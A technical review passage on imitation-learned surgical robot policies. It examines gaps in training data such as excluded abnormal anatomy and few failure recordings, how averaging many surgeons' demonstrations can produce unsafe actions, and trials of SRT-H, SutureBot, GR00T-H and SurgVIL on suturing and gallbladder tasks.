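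The manufacturer of a surgical robot controls the hardware and software that record its motion, even when a hospital uses the robot. Nelson and colleagues describe instrumenting proprietary robots as a technical obstacle that general robotics rarely faces. For example, surgeons used the da Vinci for millions of operations in 2025, yet Open-H contains only about 13 minutes of patient recordings from commercial da Vinci robots, and the released files lack measured kinematics. The research version, the dVRK, gives laboratories access to the motion data, which helps explain why so many laboratory recordings come from it.

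Hospital recordings also need approval from an ethics board and must comply with safety protocols and privacy rules. CMR Surgical contributed close to 500 hours of anonymized data, according to MedTech Spectrum's *CMR Surgical Advances Physical AI to Support the Future of Robotic Surgery*. Most of the largest open dataset therefore comes from one manufacturer, and the clinical recordings reflect the hospitals that bought its robot and the operations they used it for, which may differ from surgery in general.

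Kinematic data can be misleading even after a hospital has released it. Surgeons regularly press a clutch pedal that disconnects the handles from the instruments to move their hands back to a comfortable position, which makes parts of the recorded motion invalid as demonstrations. A video may also show several instruments when the operator is controlling only some of them. Nelson and colleagues ask contributors to document such details because someone training a policy could not infer them from the files.

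In real operations, a single image often does not determine the next action. Nelson and colleagues point out that the action also depends on what has already happened, the patient's history and the surgeon's preferences. Two surgeons may reasonably act differently at the same point in an operation, and a policy whose only input is the current image cannot account for the difference.

### Who held the controls

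Hansen and colleagues, whose recordings formed the basis for SRT-H, report that two non-clinical research assistants made the recordings after training from a surgical resident with extensive experience of the operation. One of the two recorded 31 of the 34 gallbladders and about 94% of the demonstrations, so a policy trained on them mostly copies one person's movements. In July 2025, Healthcare in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help*, drawing on a Johns Hopkins press release, instead reported that SRT-H had learned by watching videos of Johns Hopkins surgeons.

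This matters less than it may seem for the recorded tasks, because the dissection is already finished. The team also reviewed every demonstration for correct completion. A single consistent demonstrator may even be easier to copy, since Foster and colleagues showed that imitating a variable expert can take many more demonstrations. The greater loss is that the assistants never had to judge during a recording whether the anatomy was clear enough to continue, because the team had settled that beforehand.

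Each dataset in Open-H has a description that includes the operator's skill, and the examples range from an expert surgeon to a machine-learning researcher. One contributor of simulated gallbladder removals provides separate sets from experts (6.7 hours) and non-experts (about 9 hours). A developer can therefore filter by skill, but this leaves less data.

Being a surgeon doesn't guarantee a good demonstration either. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, which covers operations from 2010 to 2019, found that 87% of the surgeons had performed fewer than ten robotic gallbladder removals. It estimates that a surgeon would need to perform 300 to 450 of them to match the bile duct injury rate of ordinary keyhole surgery.

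Surgeons also often skip the critical view of safety, the check that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a white paper by Porter, Jorge and other members of a US surgical society, cites a study of 50 publicly available videos of robotic operations in which surgeons achieved the view in only four. Videos that surgeons choose to post online may be unrepresentative, but ordinary keyhole surgery shows a similar pattern. *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* analyzed 169 videos from Sichuan, China, and found that surgeons achieved the view in 18% of operations without inflammation and 10% of those with it. Those percentages exclude operations where the surgeon went straight to a fallback procedure.

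Behavior cloning copies such omissions. A policy trained on typical hospital recordings could learn to clip and cut without the check, and doing so would lower its training loss. In this respect the research assistants' recordings are better than many surgeons', because the team dissected every gallbladder to the critical view before recording.

### The missing anatomy

Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the pig tissues because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. They kept 34 gallbladders, so they rejected roughly four. The exclusion was practical because the 17-task sequence needs two separable tubes. As a result, the operator is meant to clip and cut both dissected tubes in every recorded gallbladder, and no demonstration shows the operator recognizing an extra dissected tube and leaving it intact.

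Triantafyllou, Gondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Intraoperative Variations of Cystic Artery and Duct in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, combined 27 studies of what surgeons saw during operations on 9,618 people. Among the variants were these:

| Variant | Pooled share of patients | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cystic artery behind the cystic duct | 15.0% | 5.6–31.1% |
| Cystic artery in front of the cystic duct | 10.8% | 2.3–27.4% |
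| Two cystic arteries | 7.2% | 5.0–9.7% |
| Right hepatic artery looping into the area of dissection | 6.3% | 1.7–13.4% |
| Misplaced right hepatic duct in the area of dissection | 1.0% | 0.1–2.7% |

The discussion section of the paper swaps the first two figures, and the table here follows the results section. Either way, the intervals are wide, partly because studies define normal anatomy differently. *Anatomical variations of cystic artery, cystic duct, and gall bladder* reports that the artery lay behind the duct in 256 of 298 patients (86%), so that study is very unlikely to have counted this position as unusual. Surgeons may also fail to report subtle variants.

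Scans produce another set of numbers because they show where the cystic duct joins the main bile duct, a junction surgeons often do not expose. *Anatomic Variations of the Cystic Duct in Magnetic Resonance Cholangiopancreatography in Shiraz* reports variants of the duct in 22.8% of people. *Anatomical Variations of the Gallbladder and Bile Ducts* found an unusually high junction in 24.2% of its cases and an unusually low one in 18.2%. These figures are little guide to what a policy would see while placing clips, so observations made during surgery are the better comparison.

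The human variations closest to the excluded pig tissues are an artery in front of the duct and a double artery. Between 11% and 18% of patients have at least one of these variations, depending on how many have both. Together, the two are at least as common as the anatomy Hansen and colleagues excluded. With 750,000 gallbladder removals a year in the United States, the first variation alone would affect about 80,000 patients annually.

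These variants differ in how dangerous they are. When the cystic artery crosses the cystic duct, the surgeon still has to cut both, so the main difficulty is placing the clips. A misplaced right hepatic duct is much rarer, but it drains part of the liver and has to stay intact. A policy trained only on recordings of tubes that need cutting has no example of leaving one intact.

Surgeons themselves sometimes cut the wrong duct. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports that major bile duct injuries occur in about 0.15% to 0.36% of operations. It also cites an analysis of 252 injuries, 97% of which were caused primarily by a visual illusion. Typically, the surgeon mistook the common bile duct or the common hepatic duct for the cystic duct. Only a small minority of the injuries were due to poor technical skill alone.

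Injury rates for robotic surgery are in dispute. Mullens and colleagues found injuries that needed surgical repair in 0.72% of robotic operations and 0.23% of ordinary keyhole operations. Differences in patient risk do not seem to explain the gap, because low-risk patients in the robotic group had more injuries (0.47%) than high-risk patients in the keyhole group (0.33%). But *Robotic Cholecystectomy: Outcomes, Safety, and Value in the Era of Advanced Technology* cites later studies in which experienced operators had rates between 0.0% and 0.1%. Inexperience with the robot could account for much of the difference.

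Even at the highest of these rates, surgeons injure fewer than one patient in a hundred. More than one in ten patients have unusual anatomy, so surgeons must be operating safely on nearly all of them. Recordings of those operations are therefore valuable for a robot to learn from, but ImitateCholec contains none.

The recordings also lack many of the conditions that make anatomy hard to identify in patients. Gallbladder inflammation was a reason for surgery in about 88% of the hospital patients aged 66 or older studied by Mullens and colleagues. Porter and colleagues list obesity and scar tissue from earlier operations as other complications. The pig organs came from a commercial supplier and were presumably mostly healthy. They had no circulating blood, and a clamp kept bile from leaking out of the cut duct.

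### Few failures and few labels

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that Open-H consists mostly of successful demonstrations. Only two of its 119 datasets have names that indicate failed demonstrations. One contains 299 attempts to pull tissue aside on a benchtop, and the other contains about ten minutes of simulated surgery. Together they last less than an hour, and neither is on the list of datasets used to train GR00T-H.

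Leaving failures out is reasonable for behavior cloning, which would imitate them. Failures are still useful for tasks such as teaching a program to recognize that something has gone wrong. Nelson and colleagues also want more of them for world models, which predict the next video frames from the robot's actions. A world model trained only on successful grasps may show the tissue being lifted even when the instrument has missed it.

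Recovery demonstrations fill only part of this gap. The ones in ImitateCholec show how to correct a badly aimed approach, but not how to handle torn tissue or a bleeding artery.

Labels are scarce too. Nelson and colleagues say the dataset needs labels for instrument state, tissue contact and types of failure. For the Versius recordings, they marked the stages of the operation by hand in about 25 hours of gallbladder removals and hysterectomies, then trained a network to label all 204 hours. On held-out recordings, the network identified the correct stage about 65% of the time for gallbladder removal and 75% for hysterectomy. It was 56% accurate on finer gestures in gallbladder removal. Only about 32 minutes of hernia repair have hand-drawn outlines of the anatomy.

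None of these labels identifies a crossed artery or a misplaced duct, so anyone looking for such cases in the 79 hours of human gallbladder removals would have to look through the videos.

### What an inventory can establish

Hansen and colleagues documented their exclusions, so we know that a policy trained only on ImitateCholec had no examples of a cystic artery crossing the duct. For the human recordings in Open-H, we can only make a rough estimate from the published frequencies. If each gallbladder removal took an hour, the 79 hours would represent about 79 patients. At average rates, five or six would have a double artery. The chance that none had a misplaced right hepatic duct would be (1 − 0.0103)⁷⁹, or about 44%. Even at the highest injury rate above, 0.72%, the expected number of major bile duct injuries would be less than one.

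The same calculation shows that including every available tissue would not be enough for rare variants. If pigs had a dangerous variant as often as people have a misplaced right hepatic duct, a random sample of 34 gallbladders would miss it about 70% of the time. A 95% chance of including at least one case would require about 290 gallbladders, no matter how many demonstrations were recorded on each. A team that wants its policy to learn from rare anatomy therefore has to look for such cases deliberately.

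The inventory is most useful for choosing what to test, since it doesn't establish how a policy will behave. A policy trained without examples of a crossed artery may still clip one correctly if it has learned to follow a tube wherever it runs. A policy may also mishandle a variant that is in its training data, because a handful of cases adds little to the average loss. For a policy trained on ImitateCholec, the obvious first test would use the kind of tissue that Hansen and colleagues rejected.

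## Experiments on pooling many demonstrators

Pooling demonstrations from many operators could make a surgical policy more robust, because each operator approaches the tissue a little differently and together they cover more of the positions the policy may drift into. The theory of Simchowitz and colleagues also suggests that plain behavior cloning can work well when demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path. But operators respond to the same image in different ways, and a policy that blends their responses may do something none of them would have done.

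### Two safe routes and an unsafe average

Suppose that an artery lies straight ahead of an instrument. One surgeon steers 5 mm to the left of it and another 5 mm to the right, and each supplies half of the recordings. Let a be the sideways position that the policy outputs, with the artery at 0 and left as negative. Training on squared error then minimizes

½(a + 5)² + ½(a − 5)² = a² + 25

The minimum is at a = 0, inside the artery.

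An uneven split barely helps. If 60% of the recordings go left, the best output under squared error is their mean, 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 5 = −1, and an instrument a few millimetres wide would still hit the artery from there. Under absolute error, which ACT uses, the best output is the median, so the policy takes the majority's route:

| Output with a 60/40 split | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
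|---|---|---|
| 5 mm left | 40 | **4** |
| 1 mm left | **24** | 4.8 |
| Into the artery's centre | 25 | 5 |
| 5 mm right | 60 | 6 |

If exactly as many surgeons go left as right, every position between the two routes has the same total absolute error, so the recordings do not determine which one training will produce. Adding a third route can make the artery the position with the lowest error again. Suppose a third of the surgeons pass 5 mm to the left of the artery, a third pass 5 mm to the right, and a third lift the instrument 5 mm and pass over it. The loss usually adds up the errors in each coordinate, so the best prediction is the median of each coordinate taken separately. The sideways median of −5, 0 and 5 is 0, and the height median of 0, 0 and 5 is also 0, so the policy would steer into the artery.

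A blended first step doesn't always lead to failure, because the policy soon receives a new image. Once the instrument is slightly to the left, most nearby recordings come from surgeons who passed on the left, and the policy may do the same.

A policy can also avoid the average by predicting a probability distribution with several peaks, or modes. A Gaussian mixture does this with a weighted sum of bell curves:

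π(a | o) = Σₖ wₖ N(a; μₖ, σₖ²)

With enough data from the 60/40 surgeons, training with the logarithmic loss produces one curve near −5 with weight 0.6 and another near 5 with weight 0.4. The robot draws an action from this distribution, so it passes on the left in about 60% of runs and on the right in the rest. Diffusion policies achieve a similar result without an explicit list of curves. They start from random numbers and refine them in steps until they resemble a demonstrated action, and different starting numbers can lead to different routes. If the robot draws a whole chunk of actions at once, it is less likely to set off to the left and then switch to the right.

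In *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024) tested such policies on a simulated robot arm that has to get past six obstacles. The arm can take 24 routes, and the training data held four demonstrations of each. The variety score in the table is 0 if a policy always takes the same route and 1 if it takes all 24 equally often.

| Policy | Success | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Single output, current state only | 67% | 0 |
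| Single output, with recent history | 83% | 0 |
| ACT-style | 85% | 0.22 |
| Diffusion, with recent history | 93% | 0.90 |

Each of the first two rows is an average over six training runs, and the individual policies seem to succeed either always or never. The spread between runs in the first row is about what one would expect if four policies always succeeded and two never did. The figures in the second row fit five that always succeeded and one that never did. The arm always starts from the same place, so a single-output policy repeats the same path every time, whether or not that path is safe. Most of these policies did learn a safe path, which suggests that averaging the demonstrations can cause failure but does not always do so. In another task, pushing two blocks to their targets, the ACT-style policy succeeded in 95% of runs and the best diffusion policy in 92%, so modeling more modes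 does not always improve results.

If one surgeon in ten passes dangerously close to the artery, a policy that faithfully copies the distribution of demonstrations will do the same in about one run in ten, while a policy that follows the median will not.

### When the image does not show the reason

Two of the hidden influences that Nelson and colleagues describe, the surgeon's preference and the patient's history, affect a policy differently. If the choice of side reflects only the surgeon's preference, a policy can pick either route at random and do well as long as it stays on that route.

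But suppose that surgeons go right only when an earlier operation has left hidden scar tissue on the left, and that this is true of 40% of patients. A policy that doesn't know the history and copies the surgeons' split, going left 60% of the time and right 40%, picks the wrong side in 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of operations. A policy that always goes left is wrong in 40%. More recordings can't bring the error below 40%, however many modes the policy models, because its input doesn't include the patient's surgical history.

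In *SutureBot*, Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of giving a policy one such missing fact, the points where the operator intends the needle to enter and exit the edges of a wound. They marked both points on the recordings as colored dots in the endoscope image, trained policies with and without the dots, and ran each policy ten times. To measure accuracy, they drew the targets on the practice pad in ultraviolet ink, which the policies could not see.

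With the dots, ACT's average error at the entry point fell from 3.2 mm to 1.3 mm. For π0, a general-purpose vision-language-action model, it fell from 3.9 mm to 1.0 mm. Without the dots, the policies could only aim for places where operators had tended to insert the needle. But the dots did not make the movement more reliable. ACT got the needle through both edges in ten runs without dots and nine with them. π0 did so in eight runs without dots and six with them.

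Memory can supply other missing facts, since the first part of a run often shows which route the demonstrator was following. It can also make a policy more likely to repeat its own last action, as in the copycat problem, so experiments have to measure its net effect.

### When more demonstrators lower success

The best-known measurements come from robomimic, a set of recordings and tests by Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. For each of several simulated tasks, one experienced operator made 200 demonstrations. Six other sets of 50 came from two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators, for a total of 300. The researchers trained a plain cloned policy and one with memory, BC-RNN, on each collection:

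| Task | Plain, one operator | Plain, six operators | Memory, one operator | Memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a bin | 95% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Place a square nut on a rod | 79% | 53% | 84% | 78% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17% | 11% | 71% | 65% |

The six-operator policies usually did worse despite having 100 more demonstrations. All these success rates are optimistic, because Mandlekar and colleagues report results for the best version of each policy saved during training. Choosing the version with the lowest loss on held-out data instead reduced the success rate by 10% to 100%.

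Operator skill and the number of operators vary together in this comparison, but smaller subsets of the data help separate their effects. With 100 square-nut demonstrations from the two best operators, plain cloning succeeded in 59% of runs and BC-RNN in 66%. Adding 100 demonstrations from the two worst operators lowered plain cloning's success rate to 47% but raised BC-RNN's to 73%.

Averaging seems to be part of the explanation. BC-RNN predicts a Gaussian mixture, and replacing the mixture with a single output lowered its success rate on the six-operator data, with a relative drop of 58% in the hammer task. However, even BC-RNN did best with data from a single good operator, reaching 84% success when trained on 200 square-nut demonstrations from the one experienced operator.

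In another robomimic test, one operator recorded two runs from each of 100 starting positions, one that put the can in the bin and one that deliberately threw it outside. After cloning both kinds of run, BC-RNN put the can in the bin in only 70% of attempts. The benchmark remains in use, and *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) evaluates a new method on 900 of the six-operator recordings.

A cleaner comparison comes from Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, who kept the number of recordings the same and changed who made half of them. They started with 50 square-nut demonstrations from a proficient operator, which gave a success rate of 38.7%, and then added 50 more:

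| Source of the 50 extra demonstrations | Success, all added | Success, after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| The same operator | 54.3% | 61.0% |
| Operator 2 | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| Operator 3 | 37.3% | 42.7% |
| Operator 4 | 27.3% | 37.3% |

Two operators' methods could conflict even when both were valid. In a similar task with a round nut, one operator moved across the table and then down, while another moved down and then across. Even a few conflicting demonstrations can lower a policy's success rate. In a task of putting a hammer in a drawer, the base policy, trained on 25 demonstrations, succeeded in 24.7% of runs. Adding five demonstrations from the least compatible operator cut that to 4%.

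The filter compares each new action with the predictions of five networks trained on the original operator's recordings. If the predictions differ widely, the situation is probably unlike those in the recordings, and the filter accepts any action. If the predictions agree but the new action is far from them, the filter rejects it. For operator 4, filtering only returned the policy to about its starting performance. In the hammer task, filtering did not help at all with the least compatible operator.

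Preventing the conflict worked better. Gandhi and colleagues showed new operators five example runs, then displayed a green or red signal as the operators recorded. Operators had to repeat any recording in which more than 5% conflicted with the base policy. Recordings made this way raised success by up to 25%, while those from unguided operators lowered it by 20%.

Surgical teams would have to use such a filter carefully. A surgeon who stops in a familiar-looking situation may be reacting to something the camera doesn't show, and the filter would treat the stop as a conflict.

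### Estimating whose recordings to trust

Developers could also give more weight to better demonstrators if they could identify them. In *VILD*, Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019) distinguish demonstrators who work differently but equally well from those whose work differs in quality. They argue that ordinary imitation learning averages everyone's decisions, so it tends towards average performance. Their method estimates both how far each demonstrator departs from expert behavior and a reward function that describes what the experts were trying to do.

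Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discern*, object that nobody can reliably infer expertise from recordings alone, because a poor demonstrator may be consistent and a skilled one may vary. They used quality labels for half of robomimic's 300 square-nut demonstrations to train a network that ranks short segments of a recording. In the other half, the network found 43 of the 50 best demonstrations. The same six operators had contributed to both halves, so this test was easier than ranking demonstrations by an operator who was not in the training data.

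More recently, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, reduced the number of labels to a few expert answers. They treat the recordings of each demonstrator i as a mixture of good and bad behavior:

ρᵢ = αᵢ ρ_good + (1 − αᵢ) ρ_bad

Here ρ is the frequency of each state-action pair, and αᵢ is the unknown expertise of demonstrator i. A classifier is first trained to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Actions typical of demonstrators with high αᵢ then receive high scores, and these scores are used to improve the estimates of αᵢ. The method needs at least one expert answer because otherwise swapping "good" and "bad" throughout would fit the data equally well.

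In simulated control tasks, the method matched policies trained only on the good part of the data, even when no demonstrator acted well more than about 15% of the time. It would be harder to apply to surgery because its equation assumes that all demonstrators share one kind of good behavior and one kind of bad behavior. If two skilled surgeons pass an artery on opposite sides, the method could label one route good and the other bad. It also trains the final policy by reinforcement learning against the estimated scores, which requires trial and error in the environment.

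### From three sutures in ten to five in twenty

Surgical robotics has its own evidence on pooled data, most of it from suturing. Haworth and colleagues recorded 628 needle pickups, 310 needle throws and 952 knots on a dVRK with a silicone pad. These included 454 recovery demonstrations that started from the typical failures of an early policy. They used the data to fine-tune three general-purpose VLAs and to train ACT from scratch. An upper network told each policy which task came next, much as in SRT-H. Out of ten attempts, the policies succeeded this often:

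| Policy | Pickup | Throw | Pull needle through | Tie knot | Full suture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 9 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| π0 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| GR00T N1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nelson and colleagues later wrote that ACT had significantly outperformed all the VLAs. This slightly overstates the result, because the difference from π0 narrowly missed the significance threshold that Haworth and colleagues had set (p = 0.018, against 0.0167). Still, neither pretraining on large collections of ordinary robot tasks nor the ability to model several modes, which π0 and GR00T N1 both have, gave an advantage here. Haworth and colleagues suggest that a small, fairly uniform dataset suits a small policy, and that a surgical robot differs too much from the robots used in pretraining.

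Another experiment trained one copy of π0 on 20,000 demonstrations from SRT-H, most of them from gallbladder removal, before fine-tuning it for suturing. Across the four tasks, it succeeded in 13 of 40 attempts, compared with 21 for ordinary π0. The samples are too small to show that the extra data did harm, but they show no sign of a benefit. One research assistant had made most of the SRT-H recordings, so the experiment added very few new demonstrators.

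Nelson and colleagues made a much broader attempt with GR00T-H. They took GR00T N1.6, a newer general-purpose VLA with about three billion parameters, and trained it further on 601 hours of real surgical tasks from Open-H, leaving out ultrasound, flexible endoscopy and simulation. They also removed the arms' measured state from the input, which takes away one cue a policy could use to repeat its last action. For each test, they then fine-tuned the part of the network that produces actions.

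Recordings from the Versius robot make up more than 80% of those 601 hours. Sampling every hour equally would have trained the network mainly to predict Versius movements. Nelson and colleagues capped Versius data at 20% of the training steps and sampled the other datasets in proportion to their size, so an hour from another robot counted about 20 times as much as an hour from a Versius. The cap prevents one source from dominating, but it also gives most of the weight to laboratory recordings, and it can't add variety that the smaller datasets lack.

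In the main test, GR00T-H completed the full suture in 5 of 20 attempts. ACT, GR00T N1.6 and LingBot-VA (a policy built on a video-prediction model) completed none in 20 attempts each. The difference first appeared at the needle throw, which GR00T-H got past in 12 attempts, ACT and GR00T N1.6 in 4 each, and LingBot-VA in 1.

With so few runs, GR00T-H's true success rate could plausibly be from 9% to 49%. A standard test comparing 5 out of 20 with 0 out of 20 gives p ≈ 0.05, before correcting for comparisons with three rivals. GR00T-H beat its rivals in this test, but the best recorded rate is still ACT's 3 of 10 sutures in the original study. Nelson and colleagues attribute ACT's decline to worn instruments and replaced cameras. LingBot-VA had the further disadvantages of a separate test session and only 50 hours of surgical pretraining.

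The comparison of **data efficiency** used either a third of the suturing recordings, about two hours, or all six hours. Average success on the individual tasks was:

| Policy | One third of the data | All the data |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T-H | 47% | 73% |
| ACT | 47% | 50% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 20% | 37% |

GR00T-H gained much more than ACT from the additional recordings. But the SutureBot recordings were part of the 601 hours, so GR00T-H had already trained on demonstrations of this task before fine-tuning. The table therefore does not show how well the model would learn a new task from two hours of data.

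The cross-platform test is more informative on this point. Nelson and colleagues compared GR00T-H with GR00T N1.6 on the dVRK, the Versius and MIRA, a robot from the company Virtual Incision. GR00T-H did better on all three, and the overall difference was significant (p < 0.001). The dVRK and the Versius feature heavily in GR00T-H's training data, but MIRA does not appear in it. Fine-tuning for MIRA used only 22 minutes of recordings, so the improvement suggests that some of what GR00T-H learned carries over to an unfamiliar robot. However, the test covered only needle pickup and did not include ACT.

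The most realistic test used pork belly with the skin on. Nelson and colleagues divided a complete suture into 29 steps and tested GR00T-H ten times on each, with an average success rate of 64%. It picked up the needle and completed all three knot-tying steps without a failure. It opened the wound in four of ten attempts and grasped the loose end of the thread in three to six, depending on the step. Cutting the thread was hardest, with two successes in ten for one cut and three for the other. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the speed and precision of the cutting motion may be responsible.

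Multiplying the success rates of just the 18 steps that Nelson and colleagues describe individually gives a less than 1 in 5,000 chance of completing a suture, assuming the steps are independent and the robot can't retry. The pork-belly test didn't compare GR00T-H with any other policy, so it shows what GR00T-H can do on real tissue but not how much the pooled data contributed.

### What grew along with the number of surgeons

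The number of demonstrators is only one of several differences between GR00T-H and GR00T N1.6. GR00T-H's training data also covered more robots, surgical tasks and institutions, and added hundreds of hours of recordings, including some of the test task. Its developers refined the data mix and other design choices using both trials on real robots and a simulator trained on SutureBot recordings. Any of these differences could have contributed to the five completed sutures, or to GR00T-H's higher scores on a wound shape absent from the training data.

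Training on 20,000 mostly gallbladder demonstrations did not visibly improve π0, which suggests that adding more surgical recordings is not enough by itself. The MIRA result suggests that variety across robots or tasks may matter. But the two experiments used different base models and different amounts of data, so comparing them cannot establish whether variety made the difference.

None of these surgical experiments varies the number of surgeons while holding everything else fixed. Researchers could test this effect by training one policy on 1,000 recordings from a single surgeon and another on 50 recordings from each of 20 surgeons with similar skill, using the same robot, task and type of tissue. This comparison could not be set up from Open-H's published inventory alone, because it does not list how many people operated the robots.

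Such an experiment would also need tests on unfamiliar tissue. Robomimic and the main comparisons by Gandhi and colleagues tested policies under conditions much like those in the recordings, where conflicting habits lower performance and a wider range of experience can help little. Compared with a policy trained on fewer surgeons, one trained on 20 might well score lower on an ordinary gallbladder but higher on a gallbladder with a crossed artery.

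## Robot trials on unfamiliar anatomy and tissue

Only a few groups have tested imitation-learned surgical policies on tissue that differs from their recordings, and most of these tests change how the scene looks but not the anatomy. Blood on the tissue or a different background usually doesn't change the right action, so the policy only has to find its target, whereas different anatomy can require a different action.

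### Eight gallbladders out of eight

The best-known of these trials tested SRT-H, the two-level policy for clipping and cutting. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, explains how the levels interact. Every three seconds, the upper network processes the five latest endoscope images. It outputs the name of the next task, a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs a correction, and one of 18 corrective instructions. The flag determines whether the lower network receives the task name or the correction. The lower network combines this input with images from the endoscope and the two instrument cameras, and outputs about two seconds of motion.

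During training, Kim and colleagues set the flag to "yes" for recovery demonstrations and "no" for all other recordings. In one of their videos, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the upper network redirects it to a single tube.

The upper network predicted the right task 97% of the time and the right flag value 95% of the time, but the right correction only 70% of the time. A wrong correction often does little harm because the network makes a new prediction three seconds later, but no later instruction can undo a cut.

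Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data, and it completed all 17 tasks on each one. People helped only by loading clips and changing instruments. According to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*, the robot corrected itself about six times per operation. The trial therefore included nearly 50 recoveries from the policy's own errors but only eight new anatomies, so it is much better evidence about policy-induced shift than about external shift.

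Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%, the lower end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval. A policy with that rate would succeed eight times in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.63⁸ ≈ 0.025). Researchers would need just over 1,000 consecutive operations without a serious injury to show, with the same confidence, that a policy causes one in fewer than 0.36% of operations, roughly the rate of major bile duct injury in some studies of human surgeons.

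The eight test gallbladders may all have had ordinary anatomy. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of tissues from the training recordings for abnormal anatomy, and they do not say whether they applied the same rule to the test organs. The 17-task sequence needs two separable tubes, so some screening seems likely. Even without screening, a 10% rate of abnormal anatomy would leave about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight organs were ordinary. The result is therefore almost no evidence of how the robot would handle crossed or branching arteries.

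The researchers described the trial more broadly. GDN Online reported their statement that the organs varied widely in appearance and anatomy, "mirroring the diversity encountered in human surgeries". Axel Krieger, who led the work, compared it to teaching a robot to "navigate any road, in any condition", according to The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025). The tubes may well have varied a lot in length and thickness while every organ still had two that could be separated. Less than a year later, in the Open-H paper, Nelson and colleagues, including Krieger as a senior author, called current models "fragile, failing when confronted with procedural variations", which is closer to what the evidence supports.

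Kim and colleagues deliberately moved the robot's starting position and stained the tissue with red dye to imitate blood, which the training data did not show. They write that the policy still performed well with the dye, but their project page does not give the number of trials. Dye changes the color of the tissue but does not move the tubes. It also stays in place, whereas blood from a damaged artery keeps flowing and can hide the tubes.

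Kim and colleagues also removed parts of SRT-H one at a time: the corrective instructions, the instrument cameras, the extra training of the upper network on corrections collected while the robot was operating, and the division into two networks. They compared the versions on success, duration and recovery from bad positions. They conclude that the two-level design made the policy better at recovering, though this again concerns the policy's own errors and not the patient's anatomy.

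### From a phantom to unusual gallbladders

*SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests unfamiliar anatomy more directly. The project, at Johns Hopkins and Nvidia, includes several members of the SRT-H team. The robot had to use curved scissors to cut a tube that already carried three surgical clips, without damaging other tissue. Chen and colleagues trained three policies (ACT, π0 and GR00T-H) on 700 demonstrations on a gallbladder phantom, then trained a second version of each on the same demonstrations plus 700 video clips of real pig gallbladders.

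They tested every version on the phantom, on normal *ex vivo* pig gallbladders and on abnormal ones. "Abnormal" meant either that the cystic duct and cystic artery had switched places or that nobody had fully dissected the tissue around them. The numbers of successes in 20 attempts were:

| Policy | Training data | Phantom | Normal tissue | Abnormal tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Phantom only | 16 | 3 | 3 |
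| ACT | Phantom and video | 17 | 14 | 10 |
| π0 | Phantom only | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| π0 | Phantom and video | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| GR00T-H | Phantom only | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| GR00T-H | Phantom and video | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| **All three (of 60)** | **Phantom only** | **42** | **7** | **10** |
| **All three (of 60)** | **Phantom and video** | **44** | **32** | **24** |

The policy trained only on the phantom succeeded in 70% of trials on the phantom but only 12% on normal tissue. Its success rate was no lower on abnormal anatomy, but the rate on normal tissue was already so low that these runs cannot show whether anatomy matters.

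The versions that also trained on video are more informative. They succeeded in 53% of attempts on normal tissue and 40% on abnormal tissue. With 60 attempts in each group, this gap could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a slight advantage on abnormal tissue to a disadvantage of about 30 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also don't report how many gallbladders they used. If the 20 attempts in a column came from only two or three organs, they would cover many instrument positions but few anatomies.

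The abnormal category combines two situations that call for different behavior. If the duct and artery have only switched places, the surgeon still has to cut both, so a correct cut is a real success. If the tissue is not fully dissected, a surgeon should normally keep dissecting until the critical view of safety is clear. The test counted a clean cut on the intended tube as a success in both situations, so a policy that stopped and waited would have failed. Chen and colleagues do not report separate results for the two.

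Their definition of abnormal tissue also leaves out an extra tube that must stay intact, and the crossed and branching arteries missing from ImitateCholec, which supplied the gallbladder videos.

Chen and colleagues saw two typical failures on real tissue among policies trained only on phantoms. Some misjudged the target's position, especially its depth, and some went for the wrong tube. The researchers report that both failures became less common after training with video, but they give no counts. Going for the wrong tube is more worrying because the motion can look competent. A policy could locate its target by detecting the clips or by moving to the usual side of the image, and the published totals don't show which rule the policies had learned.

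GR00T-H's pretraining on hundreds of hours of surgical recordings helped little on real tissue. After fine-tuning on the phantom, it succeeded in 9 of 40 attempts, compared with 6 of 40 for ACT, which had no surgical pretraining. The pooled data may have helped it handle real tissue, but fine-tuning on a single phantom did not preserve enough of that ability for this task.

### Learning motions from video

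ImitateCholec pairs its video with the robot's recorded motions, but Chen and colleagues trained the policies on motions estimated from the video and used the recorded ones to check the estimates. They wanted to see what a laboratory could do with ordinary surgical video, which is far more plentiful than recorded motion data.

The program estimates the instrument's motion by drawing a three-dimensional model of it and adjusting the model's position until the drawing matches the video frame. It scores each match by how similar the two images are and how well the outlines overlap, and it penalizes sudden changes in the estimated motion. A correction fitted on simulated images then reduces systematic errors in depth. The differences between successive positions become the action labels.

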